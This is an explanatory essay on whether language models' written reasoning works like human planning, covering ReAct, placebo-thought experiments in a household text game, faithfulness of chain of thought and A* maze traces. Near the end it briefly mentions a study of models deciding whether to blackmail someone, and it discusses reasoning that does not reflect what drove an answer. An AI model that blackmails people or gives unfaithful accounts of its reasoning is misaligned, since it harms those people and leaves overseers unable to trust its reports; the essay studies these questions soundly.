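# Do Language Models Plan Like People? The Assumption Behind Prompts That Ask for Written Reasoning

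## What the assumption says and how it can be tested

Language models often write text that reads like a person's plan before they answer a question or take an action. Many prompts rest on the assumption that this text is a plan. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) says that people who see a language model in human terms may take its thought processes to be "similar to the abstract plans humans make" and conclude that they must prompt it in the same manner. The paper adds that "it is unclear why this assumption should hold true."

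Bhambri and colleagues examined ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a model alternates between short written thoughts and actions. One of its test settings is AlfWorld, a text-only household game where the task might be to put a spray bottle on the toilet. Before the model makes a move, it is supposed to write that it needs to find a spray bottle, that spray bottles tend to be in cabinets or on the countertop, and that it can check these places one by one. Yao and colleagues used such thoughts to break the goal into parts, keep track of finished parts, choose the next part, and apply common sense about where things are. A person looking for a spray bottle might well think this way. Bhambri and colleagues asked why a language model should need the same words, and ran experiments in AlfWorld to find out whether it does. The question matters beyond this game because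 many papers cite ReAct, which had 2,411 citations when they wrote.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of one. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs again on the result, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

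The model starts from a prompt, which contains the user's request and often instructions and exemplars. An exemplar is a solved example for the model to imitate. ReAct's prompts for the household game contain two exemplars of the same type as the current task, and each includes both thoughts and actions.

Written reasoning is the text a model produces before its answer or action. Researchers also call it a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or, more neutrally, intermediate tokens. The model computes each new token from all the text before it, so written reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can change it. This mechanism doesn't require the text to make sense to a reader.

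At first, people prompted models to write out their reasoning. Developers later trained models to do so unasked, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe how such models are typically trained. The model is given a problem, writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer in a marked-off place, where a separate program checks it. A form of reinforcement learning then makes outputs that end in correct answers more likely and those that end in wrong answers less likely. Because the program usually checks only the answer, muddled reasoning that ends in a correct answer earns the same reward as sound reasoning, so the training does not guarantee that the reasoning is correct.

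DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that its reasoning model R1 wrote "aha" partway through a solution, as though it had just had an insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person who says "aha" is reporting a change in their own state, whereas the model's next computation differs from the previous one only in that its input is one token longer. They are right about memory, since the model carries nothing forward that it could not recompute from the text. But their objection does not settle how much happens within each computation, which could be a great deal.

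An agent is a language model running in a loop. It issues an action through a tool or a command, receives the result as new text, and acts again. ReAct's thoughts come between the actions. Each one is a think step, to which the household game replies "OK" without changing anything in the house. Kambhampati and colleagues separate tool calls from written reasoning for a related reason, which is that a tool call must have a definite meaning for the software that receives it, while no software has to interpret a think step.

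### Planning in people

Psychologists and philosophers have described human plans fairly precisely. *Images and Plans* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960), the opening chapter of a book on how plans organise behaviour, describes everyday plans as "rough, sketchy, flexible anticipations". In its example, someone brushing her teeth decides to answer a pile of neglected letters after lunch. She chooses only the activity, without listing the correspondents or drafting the replies, and works out the details (reading a letter, checking a fact, finding a stamp) when she comes to them. Such a plan is abstract in that it leaves out whatever the later situation will supply.

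Herbert Simon and Allen Newell studied harder and better-defined problems, and wrote computer programs as theories of how people solve them. According to *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*, a section of an open textbook, their 1972 book introduced the idea of general problem solving through subgoals, working backward from the goal, and means-ends analysis, in which the solver looks for a step that reduces the difference between the present state and the goal. In *Human Problem Solving*, an account of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell stress that people look ahead selectively. Their early program, the Logic Theorist, used rules of thumb to find proofs in symbolic logic. It searched about fifty branches for its more difficult proofs, while the number of possibilities in an exhaustive search would have been hundreds or thousands of digits long.

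These accounts leave out commitment. Bratman (1987), a philosopher, treats intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explained how such plans help someone with limited time to think. A woman who has planned to attend a meeting reasons about how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and takes her attendance for granted when she plans other things. Her plans can be partial, so she may decide to buy a book at the bookstore but leave open which route to take and which credit card to use. A plan has to be fairly stable, because one that she constantly reconsiders saves her no thinking. She must also be ready to give it up when circumstances change enough, and Bratman and colleagues admit that this threshold is hard to set, since she would never stop deliberating if it were too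 low and would miss things that matter if it were too high. Their account describes how a rational agent should plan, and real people fall short of it.

Human plans have this form partly because of human limits. Simon and Newell estimate that short-term memory holds about seven symbols and that storing one symbol in long-term memory takes five or ten seconds. They add that a system without these properties might solve problems in quite different ways. Bratman and colleagues explain partial, stable plans as a result of limited time and knowledge. A language model has different limits. It can draw on all the text in its input at once but must finalize its output one token at a time, so there is no obvious reason for its planning to resemble ours.

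There are still reasons to think a language model might plan like a person. Models learn from text that people wrote, and that text contains many of people's plans. Simon and Newell also held that the behaviour of an adaptive system reflects the demands of the task more than the system's own makeup. Nobody can put a spray bottle on the toilet without finding it first, so any competent searcher will behave as if finding it were a subgoal. But if the task determines the steps, seeing a model take the same steps as a person reveals little about how the model produced them.

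### What people can report about their own thinking

Anyone who compares a model's text with a human plan also needs to know how well people's words reflect their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

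Nisbett and Wilson also described an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When participants were stuck, Maier walked about the room and casually set one cord in motion. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier knew to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

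Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice are often inferring a plausible cause rather than observing the actual one, and that they are right when the two happen to match. They acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the studies are not a random sample of situations. But they added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

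Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that the value of a verbal report depends largely on what the experimenter asks for and when. Someone who thinks aloud during a task puts into words what she is attending to at that moment, and those words can be good data. If the experimenter asks for something she never attended to, she has to infer it, and her report is less reliable. Even so, Ericsson and Simon did not treat thinking aloud as a direct view of the process. They wrote that when people say they used subgoals to solve a problem, this is hardly conclusive, since it is easy to imagine a process that would give the same reply without consulting any memory of subgoals. The report is much harder to explain away if people immediately name specific subgoals that suit the problem and agree with the other evidence of how they solved it.

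Written reasoning resembles thinking aloud in that it comes before the answer. But Ericsson and Simon's test is harder for a language model to pass than for a person. A model has learned from vast amounts of human explanation, and it can produce a sentence about needing to find the soap bottle because the exemplar has one about needing to find the spray bottle. The words alone therefore don't show which process produced them.

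### Wishful names and a disagreement

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published a paper criticizing wishful mnemonics, his term for naming a piece of software after the ability its programmer hopes it has. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, reprints the central passage. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". The researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding. McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself, according to Paine (2009), a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. ReAct has an action called "think", which adds a sentence to the text and gets "OK" back. Under McDermott's rule, the action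 would be called G0034, and its designers would have to show that it implements some part of thinking.

"Chain of thought" is a similar case. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that Wei and colleagues explicitly left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'" in their paper on chain-of-thought prompting, but their title says that the prompts elicit reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such terms have a narrow technical sense and a broad human one, so readers take away the human sense while researchers can always fall back on the technical one. Fluent text makes it easier for readers to adopt the human sense. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term linguistic pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in clouds, for the impression that text resembling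 human communication has a mind behind it, whether or not the evidence supports one.

Two researchers interviewed for the Quanta essay interpret a model's chain of thought in opposite ways. Sébastien Bubeck works at OpenAI, whose general-purpose reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026. When the essay's writer asked whether the model had used outside help, such as proof-checking software, Bubeck replied that "the whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at the chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati calls such text "mumblings". He compares it to muttering to oneself to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring something useful to mind.

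Neither side has evidence that should satisfy the other. OpenAI released a summary of the written reasoning, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, and the company has not published its models' raw reasoning since 2024. A reader of the summary cannot tell how human the original looked, let alone what produced it. On the other side, the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest products. Bubeck went further and dismissed one prominent set of critical results, from Apple, as the effect of a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

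They agree on what the models can do. "We are in wondrous times," Kambhampati said of the unit distance result. Reasoning models have also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and according to Quanta Magazine nobody denies that they can produce significant and accurate results. But a correct result does not settle how the model reached it. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, rely on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but this check shows only that each step follows, not how the system arrived at it.

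Simon and Newell applied this standard even to their own program, the Logic Theorist. Its proofs showed that its methods were sufficient to prove theorems, but Simon and Newell insisted that it explained human problem solving only so far as its processes were the same as people's. They said that knowing a rabbit will come out of the hat is not the same as understanding the trick. Similarly, when a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by brute-force search, nobody thought Kasparov played that way.

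### Four claims that can fail separately

"Does the model reason like a person?" is too loose a question for an experiment. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves decline to argue over whether written reasoning is human-like, which they consider hard to pin down, and ask whether it leads to the solution in any logical sense. The assumption that Bhambri and colleagues described contains at least four claims:

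1. The text helps because of what it means.
2. The model plans internally, much as people do.
3. The text reports what drives the decision.
4. A written plan governs the actions that come after it.

Advice to prompt a model like a person relies on all of these, usually without distinguishing them. Someone who carefully writes thoughts for a model to imitate assumes that the meaning of those thoughts will help. Comparing a model's performance with and without written reasoning cannot test this assumption, because every extra token gives the model another round of computation and also changes its input, and either effect might explain a gain. A fairer test keeps the written step but changes its content, for instance by using a placebo thought, a think step that contains nothing about the task. If the model performs just as well, the meaning was not what helped.

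A written plan doesn't show whether a model plans internally, because the model could produce a tidy plan by imitation or plan without writing anything down. Evidence has to come from the activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read information out of the activations, but Freire and colleagues caution that the model may not use the information a probe finds. Researchers get more convincing evidence by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. They call this steering when they add a chosen vector. Freire and colleagues cite an intervention experiment by Li and colleagues on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation affected its behaviour. Results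 like this can establish that a model keeps track of something or looks ahead. To show that it plans as people do, researchers would also have to find something like subgoals, omitted detail and a commitment that survives small disturbances.

Users who read an agent's written reasoning to learn why it deleted a file, and then rewrite the prompt to address that reason, are assuming that the reasoning is faithful. Reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. This is easy to confuse with validity, which means that the steps are correct and lead logically to the answer. A student who copies a result from a neighbour and then writes a flawless derivation has produced valid reasoning that is not faithful, and checking the derivation won't reveal the copying. A researcher can test whether a model's reasoning is faithful with a version of the stocking experiment, by adding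 something to the prompt that shifts the answer and then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

The remaining claim is that a plan controls the agent's actions. Developers expect this both when they give the agent an instructed plan, a sequence of steps in the prompt, and when they have it write a declared plan, which they approve before it acts. Miller, Galanter and Pribram discuss an old objection to theories that credit rats with maps of their surroundings. Edwin Guthrie complained that such a theory leaves the rat "buried in thought", because it does not explain how knowing the way leads to walking it. An agent's plan remains in the input while the model computes each new action, which may or may not be enough to make the actions follow the plan. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that the plan controls the actions, because a task with only one sensible order of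 steps would produce agreement anyway. Altering or removing the plan and checking whether the actions change is a more informative test.

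## Placebo thoughts in a household game

With ReAct, researchers can test directly whether written reasoning helps because of what it means. A think step changes nothing in the game, so they can move the thoughts, scramble them or fill them with irrelevant words, and count how many tasks the agent still finishes.

### How ReAct works

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) took the idea for *ReAct* from inner speech, the silent talk people use to guide themselves through a task. They describe a cook who notes between two actions that everything is cut, so it is time to heat the water, or that there is no salt, so soy sauce can replace it. Psychologists have argued that such talk helps people regulate themselves and hold things in working memory, and Yao and colleagues wanted to give language models something similar.

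An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set A, based on its context, which is everything it has seen and done so far. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. Choosing text from L only adds that text to the context.

Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, for the household game, AlfWorld, and did not train it on the task. The model learned the format from examples that people wrote by solving tasks themselves and typing their thoughts next to their actions. Yao and colleagues considered this an advantage because the thoughts need no special design. The examples also contain a person's planning, so the method relies on a model being able to use it.

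AlfWorld has six types of task. The agent may have to put one or two objects somewhere, clean, heat or cool an object and then put it away, or examine an object under a desk lamp. A house can have more than 50 locations, and the agent sees what a location holds only when it gets there, so it helps to know where people usually keep things.

In the spray bottle exemplar, the agent first writes down the steps of the task and the likely places (four cabinets, the countertop, the toilet, two sinks and the garbage can). It starts with cabinet 1, where it finds a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. It opens cabinet 2 and sees a candle and a spray bottle. It writes that it has found the spray bottle and needs to take it next, then takes it, goes to the toilet and puts it there. Someone who knew where the bottle was could have finished in four actions. After the exemplars, the prompt presents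 the new task, such as putting a soap bottle in the toilet, and the model has to continue from there.

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on 134 games. They wrote three exemplars for each type of task and combined them in pairs to make six prompts, then made six matching prompts by deleting the thoughts. PaLM solved 71% of the games with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that didn't. People usually quote these two figures, each of which is the best of six. The six prompts with thoughts averaged 57%, and the worst reached 48%, which was higher than any prompt without thoughts.

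They also used WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction is to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The agent has to search, click through options and buy something that meets every requirement. The agent succeeded on 40% of 500 instructions with thoughts and 30.1% without them. Human experts succeeded on 59.6%.

Two further results suggested that the content of the thoughts mattered. When Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts to the goal and the current subgoal, the best prompt's success rate fell from 71% to 53%, and the agent often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal. In one episode, the agent failed after writing something false about the house. After a person deleted the false sentence and added hints to a later thought, the agent succeeded. However, the limited thoughts also came more often than ReAct's,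 and the edited episode is a single case in which the agent also received hints.

### Changing the thoughts

By 2024, Google had withdrawn PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues ran the household game with newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They changed only the exemplars and kept the new task and the game the same.

They first moved all the thoughts into one think step at the start of each exemplar and reworded them to fit, so that "now I find" became "once I find". A second version also replaced the names with "the object" and "the desired location". If the model needs to think at the moment of acting, as the cook does, both changes should make it perform worse.

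The researchers next changed the content of the thoughts. In one version, they reversed the order of the sentences within each thought, so that the agent says it needs to take the spray bottle before it says it has found it. In another, they replaced every thought with the same placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." This is not a fully neutral placebo, because prompt writers had been using such phrases in the belief that they improve answers.

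In the two remaining versions, the exemplar's agent makes mistakes. It tries to put down an object it doesn't have or close a cabinet it isn't standing at, and the game returns "Nothing happens." One version explains each mistake in a thought after it. The other gives no explanation, and its exemplar printed in the appendix has no think steps at all, which matters when interpreting the scores.

### Changing the tasks in the exemplars

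Bhambri and colleagues then restored the thoughts and varied how closely the exemplars resembled the new task. They replaced object and place names with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", and gave the exemplars a different goal location and some pointless repeated moves. They also swapped one or both exemplars for ones from another type of task, so an agent that had to heat something might see only how to put things away. A person would hardly notice some of these changes, and by the paper's count up to 80% of the actions are common to all the task types.

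The table gives the percentage of AlfWorld tasks that each model completed in the tests by Bhambri and colleagues.

| Exemplars in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3 | 44 | 70 | 43.3 |
| ReAct's thoughts | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts moved to the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40 | 50 |
| Moved to the front, names removed | 41 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
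| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Mistakes without explanation | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Mistakes with explanation | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10 | 50 |
| Other goal location, pointless moves | 30 | 42.5 | 20 | 46.6 |
| One exemplar from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both exemplars from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

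Moving the thoughts to the front raised the score of all three OpenAI models in the table and lowered Claude's a little. GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well with placebo thoughts as with real ones. GPT-4 completed 70% of its tasks without thoughts and 26.7% with them. Every model's score fell sharply when both exemplars came from another type of task.

Bhambri and colleagues infer that the thoughts are not the source of ReAct's success. On their account, the model performs approximate retrieval, finding the exemplar that resembles its task and copying it with the necessary substitutions. If so, success depends mostly on the person who writes the prompt, who has to know what type of task is coming and supply a solved example of that type. General advice or an example from a related task would not be enough.

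The prompt writer can avoid choosing an exemplar by including one for each of the six task types. Scores stayed about the same, at 32% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 50% for Claude, with the matching exemplar placed last, the position that had worked best in a trial. But the prompt became too long for GPT-3.5-Instruct's input, and the writer still has to foresee every type of task. Bhambri and colleagues advise practitioners not to put effort into writing elaborate reasoning for a specific problem.

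### What the placebo test can establish

The inference is partly right, but the placebo results support it less than they seem to. A placebo comparison is informative about a drug if the drug works better than no treatment. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 did worse with ReAct's thoughts than with none, so there was no benefit for the placebo to reproduce. The thoughts appeared to help only GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus, and both of these models scored lower with placebo thoughts than with real ones or none.

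To limit costs, Bhambri and colleagues ran GPT-4 and Claude on 60 tasks, ten of each type. Claude completed 34 with ReAct's thoughts and 18 with placebo thoughts, a gap too large to put down to chance, so the wrong kind of thought seems to have harmed it. GPT-4's improvement with the placebo, from 16 tasks to 22, could easily be luck. Claude's improvement from 26 tasks without thoughts to 34 with ReAct's could be too, so it is uncertain whether even real thoughts helped Claude.

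The paper's intervals understate some of this uncertainty. It gives a score of 30% the same 95% interval, 21% to 39%, for both GPT-3.5-Turbo on 134 tasks and Claude on 60. Using the usual formula, 100 tasks would give an interval of about that width, and 60 tasks would give roughly 18% to 42%.

How much GPT-3.5-Instruct benefited from ReAct's thoughts depends on the version of the study. The preprint of *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reports 44.7% for the model with those thoughts. The journal version reports 50.7%, although the model's other scores that appear in both versions are the same. The lower figure is barely above the 44% the model reached without thoughts. That comparison was not possible in the preprint, which had no results for agents without thoughts. GPT-4's 70%, the most awkward result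 for ReAct, appears only in the journal version.

That number also changes how to read the exemplars with mistakes. Bhambri and colleagues treat them as a weaker form of guidance and take GPT-4's 60% as evidence that guidance about future steps is unnecessary. But the printed exemplar without explanations has no think steps, so it resembles the prompt without thoughts more than it resembles ReAct. Adding explanations brought think steps back, and GPT-4 fell to 36.6% and Claude to 30%. GPT-4 did well without writing thoughts and badly in every version with them except one, where the exemplar's agent goes straight to the right place and GPT-4 reached 53.3%. These results don't support the idea that a model needs to plan in words as the cook does, but they do suggest that adding thoughts can change what an agent does, for better or worse.

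Changing the thoughts in an exemplar is also different from changing the thoughts a model writes while it plays. Bhambri and colleagues observed that the models closely copied the pattern of the exemplars, so placebo exemplars probably led to placebo thoughts. The paper prints thoughts from several versions of one task, but none from a placebo run. To find out whether a particular thought affected the next action, the researchers would have needed to replace that thought while keeping everything before it fixed, which they did not do.

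The thoughts that the paper does print come from a task to put a pencil on a shelf. With ReAct's exemplars, the agent finds the pencil and reaches shelf 1. It then writes that the shelf is empty, "so I need to find another shelf to put the pencil in", and moves on. It rejects shelf 2 because there is a mug on it, and never completes the task. With the thoughts moved to the front, the agent states the steps once and succeeds. The transcript doesn't show whether the absurd thought about the empty shelf caused the failure or was just another product of whatever went wrong.

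These models were often bad at acting on any thought. After a think step, the next action was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Bhambri and colleagues present this as evidence that models cannot act on their thoughts. It could also explain why the content of the thoughts made so little difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo, since an agent that usually fails to carry out a good plan would do little worse without one. The paper does not report how often actions were invalid without thoughts, so it isn't clear whether the thoughts increased the rate.

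### Similarity, or just knowing the commands?

The most consistent result in the study is that performance collapsed when the exemplars came from another type of task. This happened with every model, and the drops are far too large to be chance. But AlfWorld accepts only commands in a fixed form, such as "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1", and the prompt did not list them. It instructed the model to interact with a household to solve a task and gave two exemplars, so a model could learn the commands only from those exemplars.

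The appendix shows which exemplars Bhambri and colleagues substituted. An agent that had to heat an object saw exemplars of putting an object away. One that had to cool an object saw exemplars of putting two objects away, and one that had to examine something under a lamp saw exemplars of cleaning. Going by the descriptions of the tasks, five of the six substitutions left out a command that the agent needed. A person given the same exemplars would have to guess what to type, even with a sensible plan.

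Missing commands can't be the whole explanation, because two smaller tests avoided the problem. In one test, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of putting one object away and then had to put away two, which requires the same commands twice. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, it saw examples of heating an object, which include putting the object down, and then only had to put one away. Its success rate fell from 18% to zero. No competent person would fail to generalize in these cases. But both results come from one model, and the other models' results could reflect either a failure to generalize or ignorance of the commands.

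Synonyms hardly affected GPT-3.5-Instruct or Claude, while GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6%. If literal similarity were decisive, they should have hurt every model. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have fallen because of errors in the exemplar. In the printed version, "pen" was replaced with "ballpointpen" and "pot" with "saucepan" even inside other words, so "potato" became "saucepanato" and the agent types "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" instead of "open refrigerator 1". If the runs used this text, GPT-3.5-Turbo saw a demonstration of a command that the game does not accept. The test therefore mixes tolerance for synonyms with tolerance for typing errors, and Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct apparently tolerated both well.

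One example of the right type was often enough. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude scored no worse when the other example came from a different type of task, although GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 50.7% to 17.9%. This fits the retrieval account, since the prompt still contained a matching example to retrieve. It fits equally well with the idea that each command had to appear once in the prompt.

Formatting had other large effects. The Claude models scored zero until the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time, be concise and always start with the action. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. The OpenAI models therefore had a different prompt from the Claude models, so comparisons between the two groups are rough. GPT-4o, which was newer than the models in the table, scored zero in every version because it put explanations before its actions, and the program that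 ran the game could not read the actions. Bhambri and colleagues did not write a more tolerant program because they wanted all models to face the same conditions. That choice was defensible, but it means GPT-4o's zero shows only that the model failed to follow the format.

The WebShop results add little evidence. No model completed more than 9% of the shopping tasks in any version, compared with PaLM's 40%, so a placebo could hardly have lowered the scores. GPT-4 and Claude each attempted 50 tasks, so a difference of four percentage points is only two purchases. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the exemplars resembled the tasks in the original study and that their own random choice of instructions removed this resemblance, but they could not check because they did not have the original instructions.

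### Newer models

All these scores are now out of date. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and they had to infer the rules of the game from examples. Later studies have repeated several of the comparisons with better models and cleaner prompts, though some questions about the placebo remain open.

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) ran the 134 AlfWorld tasks with GPT-4o, the model that had scored zero. It completed 76.1% without thoughts and 85.1% with ReAct's thoughts. Three other models also did better with thoughts, including Llama 3.1 70B, which rose from 53.7% to 81.3%. So GPT-4's result, in which thoughts made the agent much worse, does not seem to be general. Kim and colleagues did confirm that thoughts need not come between the actions. When GPT-4o wrote one plan at the start and no further thoughts, it completed 85.8% of the tasks, about the same as with ReAct.

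Kim and colleagues also found that the kind of thought matters. ReAct's thoughts usually concern the next action, for example that the agent has found a spray bottle and needs to take it. Kim and colleagues instead asked the agent to reflect on its situation in relation to its goal, for example that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it closer to placing the bottle on the toilet. With these reflections, GPT-4o rose to 93.3%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose to 60.5%, from 29.1% with ReAct's thoughts. Thoughts that stated only the current situation or only the goal did worse than ReAct's. This is strong evidence against the view that any text works equally well, although the reflections were also somewhat longer. The better thoughts came from adapting the method to the mistakes these agents make with ReAct, such as returning to a cabinet they had just searched, so the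 result is not evidence that models plan like people.

Kim and colleagues also tested a single moment in the game, which came closer to what the placebo experiment left out. The agent had to heat an apple and throw it away, and had just opened the microwave. Holding this history fixed, they gave Llama 3.1 8B either no thought or one of three thoughts. Without a thought, the model favoured heating the apple but gave some probability to other actions. A relevant thought made it more certain, and wrong or conflicting thoughts pushed it towards inappropriate actions. Across all the tasks, thoughts reduced the average entropy of the model's choices, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the possible actions, from 1.23 to 0.30. An agent with thoughts favours its chosen action more strongly, even when the thought is mistaken. Both GPT-4o and the small Llama model failed some tasks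 with ReAct's thoughts that they completed without any.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, found a more mixed pattern on 55 AlfWorld tasks. Removing the think steps lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 94.6% to 83.6% but raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, from 89.1% to 94.6%, a gain of three tasks. A reasoning model also writes its own reasoning before it replies, so it still reasons without ReAct's think steps. On WebShop, three of the four models did better without think steps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 70.9% to 87.3%. These results also confirm that the single-digit scores in the earlier WebShop tests had more to do with the set-up than with the models' ability to shop.

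Models still depend on exemplars to some extent. When Zhou and colleagues removed the exemplars, GPT-4o fell from 89.1% to 5.5% on AlfWorld, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 89.1% to 70.9% and DeepSeek's R1 from 83.6% to 63.6%. On WebShop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better without them. Reasoning models seem to need exemplars less, but this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one, since removing the exemplars may also remove the only description of the commands. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) reports that listing the valid actions changed success on AlfWorld and a similar science game by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

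Researchers who use AlfWorld now tend to give the model that list. The starting prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) instructs the model to use ReAct, explains the format and lists the available actions at every turn, but includes no solved examples. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) also uses a written instruction and a list of actions. Researchers have kept ReAct's alternation of thoughts and actions but dropped the hand-written thoughts that Bhambri and colleagues criticized, so prompt writers no longer have to do the work that most worried those critics.

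Written reasoning can do little to improve a model's choice of action. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that has to put a cool tomato in the microwave. After picking up the tomato, the agent writes that it should examine the tomato again to check its temperature. This reasoning sounds careful, but it hardly improves on the action the model would have chosen from the prompt alone. This is a single example, chosen for illustration.

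Experiments that swap whole passages of reasoning have found larger effects. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to move files, and an announcement partway through changed which file was locked. Without reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 17 pairs of cases and the unlocked one in 4. When it wrote its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for the opposite version of the task, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. The length and style of the reasoning were presumably similar in both conditions, so the difference must come largely from its content about the files.

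*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar swap. After receiving reasoning that belonged to a different action, the model gave that action a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original action 13% to 17%. A neutral sentence, which is closer to a placebo, changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, while a sentence supporting the preferred action raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. However, text written by an experimenter can understate how much a model's own reasoning matters. In *Thought Branches* (2025), which studied models facing choices such as whether to blackmail someone, handwritten insertions had almost no effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacement sentences that the model had generated at that point changed its decisions much more.

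In the study with the neutral sentences, the text also had less influence once the model strongly preferred an action. This may partly explain why placebo thoughts did so little damage to some of the older models. For example, an agent that has just found the spray bottle does not need much written reasoning to pick it up.

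## Wrong reasoning, right answers: models trained on mazes

No program can reliably check every step of a model's ordinary written reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 can write dozens of pages about a simple question, in sentences that can be read more than one way. To avoid this problem, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, the models wrote out a search in a fixed format where each step has only one meaning. A program can check the search and the path separately, so the researchers could count how often a right answer followed wrong reasoning.

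### A search that a program can check

The search is A* (pronounced "A star"), a method from 1968 for finding the shortest route. It keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. For each cell n it adds the number of moves from the start, g(n), to an estimate of the moves still to go, h(n):

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

In these mazes, h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. At each step, the search closes the open cell with the smallest total and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it traces its steps back to get the path. Walls can only make a route longer, so h never overestimates the remaining distance, which guarantees that the path is a shortest one.

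In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) turned this search into text for a model to learn from. Their example is a three-by-three grid with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). At the start, g is 0 and h is 1 + 2 = 3. The cell beside the start, (1, 2), is a wall, so the only way out is through (0, 1). In the text, "create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" explores it. The first two numbers are the cell's position, and the two marked "c" are g and h.

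| Search trace | What happens | g + h |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start goes on the open list | 0 + 3 |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | The search explores the start | 0 + 3 |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Its one free neighbour goes on the list | 1 + 2 |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | The search explores that neighbour | 1 + 2 |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | A new cell goes on the list | 2 + 1 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | So does another, with the same total | 2 + 1 |
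| close 0 0 c2 c1 | The search breaks the tie and explores the first | 2 + 1 |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | The goal goes on the list | 3 + 0 |
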